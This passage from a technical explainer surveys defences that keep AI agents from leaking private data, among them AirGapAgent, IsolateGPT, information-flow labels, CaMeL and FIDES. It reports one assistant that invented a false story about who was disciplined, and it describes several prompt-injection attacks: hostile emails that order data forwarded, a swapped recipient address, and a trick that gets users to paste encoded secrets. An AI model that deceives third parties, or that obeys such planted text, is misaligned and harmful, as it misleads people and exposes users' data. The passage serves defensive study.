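Vaguer wording had the lowest combined score, below even no protection. It hinted at the truth and sounded evasive, and the models tended to move closer to the real answer when questioned. Xiao and colleagues recommend the invented substitute, which they call pseudonymisation. It scored higher than leaving the fact out because it was more useful, but leaving the fact out had the lowest leak score for all seven models, even after follow-up questions.

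The obvious objection is that an invented reason is a lie. Xiao and colleagues answer that people are entitled to control what others learn about them, and that the manager needs to know only when the employee will be away. They limit the method to facts about the user and exclude medical, legal and safety matters. But in one of their examples, the assistant breaks that limit to protect a colleague who had been disciplined. It tells the user's partner that the person involved was someone else, and makes up a different incident. The simulated recipient had no instructions to look for deception, and the study did not measure what happens when someone discovers the lie. An assistant that invents reasons could make people trust its user much less, so leaving the fact out seems the safer default.

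### Selecting the data before anyone else speaks

All these methods leave the private facts in the context and depend on the model to handle them well. Data minimisation means giving a system only the data its task needs, so that the model has less to misjudge. Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, divided the work between two models:

1. The user states the task, such as booking a table at a particular restaurant, before the assistant contacts anyone.
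2. The first model, called the minimiser, goes through the fields in the user's profile and decides whether the task calls for each one. It also follows a general privacy instruction, such as to share only what the goal requires.
3. The second model receives the task and the selected data, and talks to the restaurant.
4. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the second model cannot supply it. The request can go to the user, who may approve that item.

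The minimiser receives nothing the restaurant says, so a made-up reason for sharing cannot affect which data it selects. In one attack, the outsider claimed that aliens had invaded and would destroy the Earth unless the assistant revealed the user's age. Such a story may still lead the second model to share data, but only data it has received.

The team tested the design on 20 invented profiles with 26 fields each and eight tasks. When one Gemini Ultra model held all the data, it protected 88.5% of the private items against plain questions and 33.1% against manipulative ones. With the minimiser, those figures rose to 96.8% and 93.2%. The improvement on plain questions shows that the design also reduces ordinary misjudgement. However, the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answered correctly fell from 91.6% to 83.9%.

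These models date from 2024, and Gemini Ultra's results are probably inflated because it also wrote the answer key. A later model might select data more accurately, but three weaknesses come from the design.

The minimiser needs a precise task. When the team named only a general area, such as recommendations, average protection against plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, and for a request about films it fell from 95.7% to 50.0%. People often give assistants loose instructions, so this could be a common problem.

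Another limitation is that some data turns out to be needed only partway through a conversation. A doctor's office may ask about the patient's habits, which were not part of the booking request, and the assistant then has to go back to the user. The experiments used one question and one answer at a time, so they do not show how often this would happen. The assistant could run the minimiser again with the new request, but the minimiser would then see the outsider's words, and it is the one component the design shields from them.

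The design also assumes that the user's stored data is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a profile of 26 fields, but a mailbox contains text from strangers. In the Project X example, a minimiser could leave out the clinic letter and keep the progress reports. But it would have to read the mail to do so, including the stranger's email, which could contain text written to influence the selection.

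### One compartment per application

*IsolateGPT* (2024) divides the assistant by application. A central hub receives the user's requests, and each application runs in its own compartment, called a spoke, with its own model and memory. The spokes are separate processes, which is also how web browsers such as Chrome isolate their parts.

Suppose the user wants to email a file from a cloud drive. The hub makes a plan and starts the email spoke, which works out its own steps. The email spoke cannot access the drive directly, so data passes between them through a fixed protocol. Ordinary software, not a language model, relays the messages, which must follow a set format.

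This stops an application from browsing through everything the assistant can access. It offers less protection when a task requires two applications to share data, because a correctly formatted message can still contain a fact that shouldn't be shared. It also doesn't prevent misjudgements inside a single application. The clinic letter and the progress reports arrive in the same mailbox, so isolating the mailbox from other applications doesn't separate them from each other.

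### Checking each document at retrieval

A finer barrier can go around each document. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, designed one for organisations such as clinics, where many people use the same assistant to search shared records. A search goes through these steps:

1. The assistant sends a query on behalf of the person asking.
2. A search component finds matching documents but returns only their identifiers.
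3. A gate, which is ordinary software, compares the person's role with the document's label. The label lists the roles that may read the document and how sensitive it is. For a patient's record, the gate also checks that the person is assigned to that patient.
4. The system fetches the documents that pass and adds them to the model's context. Everything else stays out.

The gate never reads the wording of the request, so clever phrasing cannot widen access. Needs that arise partway through a task are less of a problem than with AirGapAgent, because each new search triggers a new check.

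Thornton and colleagues tested every pairing of 24 people with 105 invented documents, which gave 2,520 decisions. With labels written by a person, the gate followed the policy in all of them. This shows that the software works, but the test didn't measure whether the policy is good.

The results were worse when language models wrote the labels. Across seven set-ups using six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, the models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents, but the exact list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. As a result, the gate wrongly released documents in 9 to 64 decisions and wrongly refused them in 26 to 100.

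Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the one person who wrote the original labels. But that cannot explain why between 13 and 124 decisions changed when the team repeated the labelling five times with identical requests. Taking a majority vote did not reliably help. Thornton and colleagues argue that more capable models will not solve this, because a document's contents do not determine who should read it. A model could still draft the descriptive parts of a label for a responsible person to check.

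Like ordinary file permissions, the gate is less useful for a personal assistant because users are allowed to read everything in their own mailbox. It would let the assistant read the clinic letter while preparing a message to the manager. Thornton and colleagues state that the gate controls only what reaches the model, not what the model outputs afterwards.

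## Labelling data and checking the labels before each action

Information-flow control continues to restrict how data can be used after the model has read it. The program around the agent labels each piece of incoming data with its restrictions, applies those restrictions to anything derived from the data, and checks the labels before the agent acts. The agent can then read the clinic letter but cannot send its contents to the manager.

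### From military files to phone apps

The method began in military computing. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) modelled a multi-user computer holding files at several classification levels. They defined a compromise as access without the right clearance or without a need to know. They also insisted that answers from such a model be absolute, not probable, whereas filters and training only lower the rate at which attacks succeed.

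Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains the two central rules of the Bell-LaPadula model. A program may read only files at or below its own security level and write only to files at or above it. Sandhu explains that the write rule is needed because a program may contain hidden code that serves somebody else's purposes. A person with secret clearance can still write an unclassified memo, because people are trusted to leave the secrets out.

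In Sandhu's example, Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Harry gives Dick a useful text editor that also copies the file, without Dick's knowledge, into a new one that Harry can open. Every permission check succeeds, because Dick may read the file and create new ones. The rule on writing prevents the theft, because an editor that runs at the secret level to read the file can only make secret copies, which Harry has no clearance to open. An agent that has read the stranger's email is in much the same position as Dick's editor, since it has the user's access and may be following somebody else's instructions.

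Biba, also in the 1970s, applied the same idea to integrity, to keep unreliable data from reaching something important. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. Sandhu shows that this is the Bell-LaPadula model with the scale inverted. If untrusted data goes at the top of the scale, alongside secret data, then data may only move up, and one label can record both secrecy and integrity.

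*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) supplied the general theory that agent designs now use. It separates the right to read information from the right to pass it on, and ordinary file permissions do not control the latter. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a text that combines medical and financial information may go only into a file cleared for both.

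*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) brought the method to smartphones. It is a modified version of Android that labels personal data at its source, such as the GPS receiver or the address book. The labels stay with the data as apps copy it between variables, files and messages to other apps, which is called taint tracking. When labelled data reaches a sink, usually the network connection, TaintDroid records which app sent it and where it went.

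The team ran 30 popular apps under TaintDroid and recorded 105 transmissions of labelled data, of which 37 were clearly legitimate. Half of the apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. Tracking slowed a processor-heavy test by about 14%. TaintDroid only logged the transmissions, which is enough for finding apps that mishandle data. An agent needs a check that can block an action, because a sent email can't be taken back.

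### Labels, order and join

In the simplest scheme, each label marks data as either public or secret, and as either trusted or untrusted. Costa and colleagues also describe a finer scheme, better suited to a mailbox, in which each label lists the people who may read the data (confidentiality) and the people who may have written it (integrity).

Suppose the agent summarises two emails together. The summary may reveal something from either of them, so only people who may read both should read it. Its set of readers is the intersection of the two original sets:

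{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Anyone who wrote either email may have influenced the summary, so its set of possible writers is the union:

{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

Combining data can therefore remove readers but never add them, and can add writers but never remove them.

The operation that combines two labels is the join, written ⊔. It depends on an order, written ⊑, where ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data labelled ℓ₁ may flow to a place labelled ℓ₂, because ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive. In terms of the sets:

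- for readers, S₁ ⊑ S₂ when S₂ ⊆ S₁, since fewer readers means a stricter label;
- for writers, W₁ ⊑ W₂ when W₁ ⊆ W₂, since more possible writers means less certainty about who influenced the data;
- for a full label, ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ when both of these hold.

The join of two labels is their least upper bound, meaning the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as each of them. A set of labels with an order like this and a join for every pair is a lattice. (Strictly, a lattice also needs a matching operation in the other direction, which agents don't use.)

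Denning derived these properties from what it means for information to flow. Suppose a system lets a program store a + b in a file but forbids it to store a alone. The ban is ineffective because anyone can store a by running the permitted program with b = 0. The label on a combination must therefore be at least as strict as the label on each part.

Data that combines a and b needs no stricter label than one that covers each separately, because a file that may receive each of them can end up holding both anyway. A lattice therefore cannot protect facts that are sensitive only in combination, because anyone who may read each fact may also read the two together.

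With n people there are 2ⁿ possible sets of readers, but an agent's program doesn't have to list them all, because it can work out each label when it needs one. In a military scheme that Sandhu describes, only 21 of the 1,024 possible labels were in use.

### Tracking labels through the agent loop

Costa and colleagues add labels to the ordinary agent loop. In the simplest version, the program keeps a single label, ℓ, for the whole context:

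1. The program puts the developer's instructions and the user's request into the context. It sets ℓ to "trusted, readable by anyone".
2. The program sends the context to the model and gives the model's output the label ℓ.
3. If the output is a tool call, the program checks its labels against the rule for that tool. If the check fails, the program refuses the call and stops.
4. If the check succeeds, the program runs the tool. It labels the result with the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on all the data the tool read. Any data the tool writes gets the same label.
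5. The program adds the result to the context, replaces ℓ with ℓ ⊔ ℓ_result, and goes back to step 2.
6. If the output is a final answer, the program shows it to the user.

The program labels a hostile email by its origin and then compares sets, so this loop doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack, and an attacker gains nothing by rewording the email. Data keeps its label when the agent writes it to a file. If the agent copies the clinic letter into a new document, the document carries the letter's restrictions, and they return to the context when the agent next opens that document. A tool can label its whole result, each email in it, or a single field such as the subject line.

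The default starting label suits a request such as "summarise this week's mail", but it would mark a diagnosis typed into the request as public. Costa and colleagues allow a stricter starting label, which an assistant for personal use would often need.

They also treat showing an answer to the user as harmless, so step 6 has no check. EchoLeak and SearchLeak, which sent data out through images in Copilot's answers, show why that can be a mistake. If an assistant's answers can load images, the program should check those answers as it would check a message to an outsider. The design allows this because the program can check any output from the model.

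### The trusted-action and permitted-flow rules

Calls with no outside effects, such as reading the calendar, need no check. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for other calls. In these rules, ℓ_f is the label on the choice of tool, and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ are the labels on its arguments.

- **Trusted-action rule.** The program runs a consequential action only if ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ is trusted. In other words, untrusted data must not have influenced the decision to act or the details of the action.
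- **Permitted-flow rule.** If a call sends data with the set of readers S to the recipients R, the program runs it only if R ⊆ S. Every recipient must be someone who may read the data.

The rules' names come from Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* expresses both rules as upper limits on labels. A tool has a maximum label for the decision to call it and another for each argument, and the call may run only if every actual label is ⊑ its maximum. The trusted-action rule sets the maximum to (T, ⊤), where T means trusted and ⊤ means no limit. The permitted-flow rule sets it to (⊤, R) for the data that the call sends. In the simple loop, the model writes the whole call in one output, so the tool choice and all the arguments have the same label, ℓ.

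The permitted-flow rule doesn't stop prompt injection by itself. A hostile email could still make the agent delete files or send the manager an absurd message. The rule only protects secrecy, by preventing an attacker from making the agent send data to anyone who isn't already allowed to read it.

The trusted-action rule keeps attackers from steering consequential actions, but in a trusted context it lets the agent send anything to anyone. Costa and colleagues compare this to robust declassification, which means deliberately relaxing a secrecy label in a way that an attacker cannot bring about. They argue that a disclosure made in a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional. This is reasonable if the concern is attackers, but it is a much weaker claim about the user's wishes, because the model may mention the clinic to the manager even though nobody intends it to.

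Requiring an agent to satisfy both rules before it sends data therefore gives the strongest protection. Kolluri and colleagues generally require a trusted context for consequential actions, but they allow a tool to send data out if it satisfies either rule.

### The rules applied to the Project X mailbox

The Project X example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, wrote the progress reports and copied in the manager, and the program labels the mail like this:

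| Item | Who may read it | Who wrote it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's report | {user, Ana, manager} | Ana | Trusted |
| Ben's report | {user, Ben, manager} | Ben | Trusted |
| Clinic letter | {user, clinic} | The clinic | Trusted |
| Stranger's email | Anyone | The stranger | Untrusted |

After the agent has read the two reports, the context's readers are {user, Ana, manager} ∩ {user, Ben, manager} = {user, manager}. The agent may send the summary to the manager, who is in this set, but not to Ana, because the summary could contain something from Ben's report, which she isn't allowed to read.

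If the agent also reads the clinic letter, the set becomes {user, manager} ∩ {user, clinic} = {user}. The permitted-flow rule then blocks a message to the manager, even if the summary never mentions the clinic. It also blocks a message to the clinic, such as one to change the appointment, because the context still contains the project reports.

The stranger's email doesn't change the set of readers, because anyone may read the email. But it adds the stranger to the set of possible writers, which makes the whole context untrusted. The trusted-action rule then blocks every consequential action, including sending the summary. The table shows whether a message to the manager satisfies each rule.

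| What the agent has read | Context's label | Trusted-action rule | Permitted-flow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports | Trusted, {user, manager} | Yes | Yes |
| Both reports and the clinic letter | Trusted, {user} | Yes | No |
| Both reports and the stranger's email | Untrusted, {user, manager} | No | Yes |
| All four items | Untrusted, {user} | No | No |

A program that requires an action to pass both rules sends the summary only when the agent has read nothing but the reports. A program that requires it to pass only one blocks the summary only when all four items are in the context. Both programs prevent the theft by blocking mail forwarded to the stranger, who is not a permitted reader and whose email has made the context untrusted. Only the stricter program prevents the misjudgement, because the lenient one lets an agent that has read only trusted mail tell the manager about the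 appointment in the clinic letter.

These results depend on the labels. If the program had labelled the stranger's email as readable only by its sender and recipient, the context's set of permitted readers would have shrunk to {user}. Under the permitted-flow rule, any unsolicited email, even one containing no instructions, could then have stopped the agent from writing to the manager.

### Label creep

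Many of these refusals are false alarms. A summary written after the agent has read the clinic letter may contain only project news, but the program cannot reliably check this. TaintDroid could track a value from one variable to the next, so an app could read the user's location and still send unrelated text without the location's label. A language model's output can't be traced back to particular inputs in this way, so the program gives every output the label of everything the model has read, and that label can only become stricter as the conversation goes on.

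The result is label creep, the build-up of restrictive labels until they block harmless actions too. Reading two emails with no reader in common except the user is enough to reduce the set of readers to {user}, and the permitted-flow rule then forbids the agent to write to anyone else. After the agent reads even one project email, the rule stops it from looking up train times on the web, because the search terms would go to outsiders.

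The order of actions also matters, because an agent can send the summary before it opens the clinic letter but not afterwards. Kolluri and colleagues report that strict checks on agents have reduced the share of completed AgentDojo tasks by up to 30%, though that figure also covers more elaborate designs.

Older systems had the same difficulty. Denning describes Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, which labelled each running program with the join of the labels on everything it had read and never lowered the label. Biba considered a similar integrity policy and warned that a program could ruin its own work by reading the wrong file, and could recover only by starting again. Enck and colleagues mention "taint explosion" in trackers that follow individual processor instructions, where one wrongly labelled value can spread its label through much of the system.

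The military remedy was to separate work by classification level. Sandhu explains that someone with secret clearance who wanted to write an unclassified document had to log in again at the unclassified level, where they couldn't open secret files. The equivalent for an assistant is a new conversation, which resets the label but also discards everything the assistant has read. This works for a task like looking up train times, but not when a user wants the assistant to read a stranger's message and then act on it, because the assistant needs the text that makes its context untrusted.

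## CaMeL: planning before any untrusted data is read

If an assistant chooses its actions before opening a stranger's email, the email cannot influence that choice. CaMeL, a 2025 design, works this way. It builds on an earlier proposal to divide an assistant's work between two language models.

### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a planner model and a quarantined model. The planner model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees the text of an email or web page. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so instructions planted in the text cannot make it send or delete anything. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, sits between them. A request to summarise the latest email would go like this:

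1. The planner model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
2. The planner model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the real text in place of the name and sends it to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and reports to the planner model only that the summary is ready.
4. The planner model requests that the user be shown $VAR2, and the controller fills in the text.

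The planner model handles only variable names. It must not see the email or the quarantined model's summary of it, because a hostile email could make that model put new instructions in the summary. Willison allows one exception, for answers that the controller can check against a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent".

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced CaMeL, describes a gap in this pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner model produces the right plan, which is to read the notes, find the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model has to find the address, and a line planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant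 then follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker.

### From a request to a program

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", keeps the two models and adds labels to the data that passes between them. It calls these labels capabilities. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that a capability records where a value came from (its sources) and who may read it (its readers). These are the integrity and confidentiality parts of the labels described earlier. A task goes through these steps:

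1. The planner model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the user's data. It writes a complete program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and records which values each new value depends on.
3. When the program calls a tool, the interpreter stores the result in a variable and attaches capabilities to it.
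4. When the program needs something from a piece of free text, it calls the quarantined model like any other function and specifies the type of answer it expects, such as a date, an email address or a string of text. The answer inherits the restrictions of everything the quarantined model read.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that examines the arguments and their capabilities and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

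The restrictions on Python make the program easier to track. For example, a CaMeL program may not define its own functions, as Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo tasks still averaged about 52 lines, five tool calls and four branches.

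The type of an answer limits what planted text can do. If the program expects a yes or no, an attacker can at most make the answer wrong. But a string can contain almost anything, and an email address can have the right format and still belong to the attacker. Types alone would therefore not have protected Bob's document.

The division of work also helps privacy. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that the company running the planner model sees the request but not the contents of the mailbox. Reading text is easier than planning, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own machine.

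### The capabilities in the Project X example

For the request to summarise the week's mail about Project X and send the summary to the manager, the planner model might write this simplified program:

```python
mail = search_mail(days=7)
summary = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Summarise the news about Project X in these emails: {mail}",
    output_schema=str,
)
manager = get_contact("manager")
send_email(recipient=manager.email, subject="Project X", body=summary)
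```

Suppose the policy for sending email makes two checks:

```python
def send_email_policy(recipient, body):
    if not from_trusted_source(recipient):
        return Denied("The address came from an untrusted source")
    if not may_read(recipient, body):
        return Denied("The recipient may not read this text")
    return Allowed()
```

The search returns the reports from Ana and Ben, the clinic letter and the stranger's email. With the same permitted readers as before, the values have these capabilities:

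| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `mail` | Ana, Ben, the clinic, the stranger | {user} |
| `summary` | The same four, through the quarantined model | {user} |
| `manager.email` | The user's contacts | {user, manager} |

Only the user may read all four emails, so only the user may read the summary. When the program reaches `send_email`, the manager's address passes the first check because it came from the user's contacts. The call fails the second check because the manager may not read the summary. The interpreter blocks the call, and the assistant could then ask the user to approve the message.

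A narrower search avoids the refusal. If the program searches for "Project X" and gets only the two reports and the stranger's email, the readers of the summary are {user, manager} and the message is sent. If the whole context had a single label, the trusted-action rule would have blocked the message because of the stranger's email. CaMeL allows the message because the planner model decided to send it before any email was read, and this policy does not check who wrote its text.

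Labelling each variable separately also reduces label creep. The same program could fetch the clinic letter, add the appointment to the user's calendar and still send the project summary, because the letter and the summary are in different variables.

### What the plan prevents and what the capabilities prevent

The stranger's email asks the assistant to forward a message, but the program's only instruction to send anything is addressed to the manager. The quarantined model may read the stranger's instruction and even repeat it, but the interpreter runs only the program that the planner model wrote. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it cannot add a new one. If the plan included a branch that alerts a client whenever a report mentions a delay,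 a false report could trigger the alert.

The fixed plan does not protect the data used in planned actions. In the example of Bob's document, the plan already includes sending an email, and the attacker changes only the address. Capabilities can stop this because the address is labelled as coming from the meeting notes, and the document is labelled with the people who may read it. Even when there is no attacker, they also stop the assistant from mistakenly sending the manager a summary that draws on the clinic letter.

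*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates how much of the protection comes from planning first, using AgentDojo's 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97, the attack needs a tool call or a file that the plan for the user's task would never include, such as a payment when the user only wants a list of recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan already contains steps that the attacker could use. Planning first should therefore defeat about two thirds of these attacks without any policy. The proportion would differ for an assistant that mostly sends messages, because almost every plan would then include the message-sending tool that attackers prefer.

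### How planted text can still corrupt a summary

The stranger's email might falsely claim that Project X has lost its funding, without giving any instructions, or it might tell any model summarising the mail to report this. The quarantined model could then include the claim in its summary. The interpreter would send this false report to the manager in the user's name, because the summary is still a string, the manager is still the right recipient, and everyone involved may read the text.

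The CaMeL paper explicitly leaves this kind of attack out of scope unless it causes private data to leak. A stricter policy could require every source of the message to be trusted, but then the assistant could never send a summary that drew on an outsider's email.

A corrupted answer can cause a leak if it persuades the user to act. In Willison's 2023 example, a planted instruction makes the quarantined model encode private text as a meaningless-looking string and tell the user that pasting it into a certain website will produce a funny picture of a monkey. CaMeL's rules allow the user to see the string because the user may read all of the data, and CaMeL can't control what the user pastes into a website. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a simpler version, in which a summary repeats a line from a PDF telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address.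 They suggest scanning answers for such instructions before the user sees them, which would help against crude attempts but would bring back the weaknesses of filters.

The capabilities also don't restrict data by relevance. If Ana's report mentions a colleague's divorce and the manager is allowed to read the report, the quarantined model may include the divorce in the summary, and the policy won't block it.

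### Results on AgentDojo

The CaMeL paper reports that the system solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The paper's first version gave 67%, the figure Tallam and Miller use. The abstract says the tasks were solved "with provable security", but it does not say whether the policies were on when CaMeL scored 77%. This matters because Garby and colleagues found that turning the policies on roughly halved the share of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

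The extra model calls have a cost too. For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. (Tokens are the pieces of text by which companies usually charge for model use.)

Odersky and colleagues reprint CaMeL's results for two models in each of AgentDojo's environments, without a policy setting:

| Environment | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: successful attacks | o4-mini-high: tasks completed | o4-mini-high: successful attacks |
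|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 0 of 144 | 62.5% | 1 of 144 |
| Office | 53.8% | 0 of 574 | 81.4% | 0 of 574 |
| Slack | 48.6% | 0 of 105 | 68.6% | 0 of 105 |
| Travel | 1.4% | 0 of 140 | 74.3% | 0 of 140 |

These percentages appear to measure utility under attack, so they are not directly comparable with the 77%. The travel environment has only 20 user tasks, so the lowest nonzero score without attacks would be 5%. A score of 1.4% matches 2 of the 140 runs with an attack.

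Only one attack succeeded in 1,926 runs, but the models varied much more in how often they completed the user's task. Across all four environments, o4-mini-high completed the task in about 76% of these runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 45%. Gemini failed nearly all of its travel tasks, so the absence of successful attacks there is weaker evidence of security.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) quotes CaMeL's published scores for GPT-4o, again without a policy setting, as 53.6% of tasks completed without an attack, 54.5% under attack and no successful attacks. In the paper's own runs, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 83.0% of tasks without an attack and 50.0% under attack, and 57.7% of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, GPT-4o therefore completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent when there was no attack, but slightly more under attack.

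Garby and colleagues explain the two attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in its own evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The CaMeL paper treats this as outside its threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews in which the attacker had planted a recommendation. AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the attacker's text appeared in the answer. Neither attack added an action to the plan, but the misdirected payment would still be a serious failure for the user.

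CaMeL's published scores date from 2025 and come from models that are now old, but tests from 2026 also show strong security and a large drop in completed tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against attacks that adapt to the defence. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack.

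Some of these losses may come from a poor match between CaMeL and the model running it. The planner model has to write one program that the interpreter can run, and not every model does this reliably. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with MiniMax-M2.7 and found 5,581 cases where both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped with a message, so much of the low attack success rate in that test came from the agent doing very little.

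### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

Some problems would remain even if the planner model were better at programming. Suppose Ana emails the user a list of jobs for Project X, and the user tells the assistant to do what the email asks. The jobs might be to book a room, share a file or cancel an order. The planner model has to write the program before the email is read, so it cannot know which tools the program should call.

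The planner model has three options, none of them good. It can write a program that shows the user the list and stops, so the user must make a new request for each job. It can refuse. Or it can write a program that repeatedly queries the quarantined model for the next step and has a branch ready for every tool. That program would do the jobs, but it would give control to whoever wrote the email.

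Garby and colleagues saw a planner model do this on an AgentDojo banking task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the model wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, and two attacks succeeded that a fixed plan should have prevented. Policies can still block the worst calls in such a program, but they are then the only protection.

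Foerster and colleagues, who include two of CaMeL's designers, call this a fundamental limitation of keeping planning separate from untrusted data. The limitation applies only when the data determines which actions to take. "Pay the bill in this file" is easier, because the planner model can write a program that reads an amount and an account number and then makes a payment, with the values left blank. The policy must then determine whether an account number from that file is trustworthy enough.

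Ma and colleagues sort tasks along the same lines. The user may specify everything, leave only the details to outside data, or let that data determine the action, as in a request to "do all the tasks on my TODO list" at some web address. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the data determined the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups. An ordinary agent is therefore most at risk on the tasks that CaMeL cannot plan. That makes the lost usefulness easier to justify, though people delegate such tasks because they don't want to read the list themselves.

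Early planning also causes problems in less extreme tasks. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected attachment can open it and change course. A CaMeL program can do so only if the planner model wrote a branch for that case in advance. The planner model must also write code that fits each tool's output format without access to the output.

### The limits that CaMeL's designers accept

Schmidt Sciences, which helped fund the project, says in *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that CaMeL fended off all known prompt injection attacks. But the CaMeL paper, as quoted by Willison, states that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved."

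The paper's two practical reasons are that people have to write and maintain the policies, and that a policy that is too strict will send the user a stream of requests for approval. After enough of these, users may start to approve everything, including requests they should refuse. Foerster and colleagues add that no method exists for deriving the policies automatically, and that people differ in what they are willing to share. They expect a specially trained model would have to help write the rules, and they acknowledge that its rules could be wrong.

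CaMeL can also waste work because its interpreter checks a call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can run almost to the end before a policy refuses the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues built an addition to CaMeL that examines the whole program before it starts. It maps the possible paths through the program and tests them against rules such as "get approval before isolating a computer". If a path breaks a rule, the software reports that path to the planner model, which can rewrite the program. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular email, can still be checked only while the program runs.

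CaMeL's designers also described a formal proof of its security as important future work. Without that proof, the guarantee depends on CaMeL's interpreter tracking every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it does not. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the guarantee can also fail when one CaMeL agent passes text to another.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, expect CaMeL to lose fewer tasks as models get better at writing code. The large gap between its results with o4-mini-high and with Gemini 2.5 Pro supports this. Foerster and colleagues had planner models write complete plans for operating a computer through its screen, and the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Neither result helps when an email's contents determine what the assistant should do, because a model cannot plan for instructions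 it has not read, however well it writes code.

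## FIDES: hiding only what would raise the label

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2025, plans one step at a time. The planner model chooses a tool call, gets the result and then chooses the next call, as in the ordinary agent loop. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES doesn't need a complete plan before it reads any data, so it can respond to text it did not expect.

In the ordinary step-by-step loop, every result enters the context, which causes label creep. FIDES hides only the results that would make the context's label stricter, and the planner model sees everything else in full.

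### Storing results in variables

The program around the planner model keeps the conversation, the context's label ℓ and a memory of named variables. When a tool returns a result with the label ℓ_r, the agent continues like this:

1. The program compares the two labels. If ℓ_r ⊑ ℓ, the result can't make the context's label any stricter, so the program adds the result to the conversation.
2. Otherwise, the program stores the result and its label in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the conversation. The context's label stays the same.
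3. If the result is a list or a record, the program makes the same comparison for each part. The planner model may then see an email's sender and date next to a variable name that stands for the body.
4. The planner model requests its next tool call, and may use a variable name as an argument.
5. The program replaces the name with the stored value, checks the call against the rules and runs it if it passes.

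A value from a variable keeps its own label, so the decision to call a tool can be trusted even when one of the arguments is not. For example, a rule for sending messages could require that the decision and the recipient be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the body.

In the Project X example, the user wants a summary of the week's mail sent to the manager. Suppose the context starts with the label "trusted, readable by the user and the manager". The program would then treat the mail as follows:

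| Item | Who may read it | Integrity | What the planner model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's report | {user, Ana, manager} | Trusted | The text |
| Ben's report | {user, Ben, manager} | Trusted | The text |
| Clinic letter | {user, clinic} | Trusted | A variable name |
| Stranger's email | Anyone | Untrusted | A variable name |

The planner model can summarise the two reports itself and send the summary, because the context's label satisfies both the trusted-action rule and the permitted-flow rule. Simple taint tracking would have blocked the message once the planner had read all four items.

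This result depends on the starting label. With the usual default, "trusted, readable by anyone", the program would hide both reports too, because each has a limited set of readers. Almost everything in a mailbox is private, so the default would leave the planner model with little except variable names. A starting label that matches the recipients avoids this, but someone has to set it for each request.

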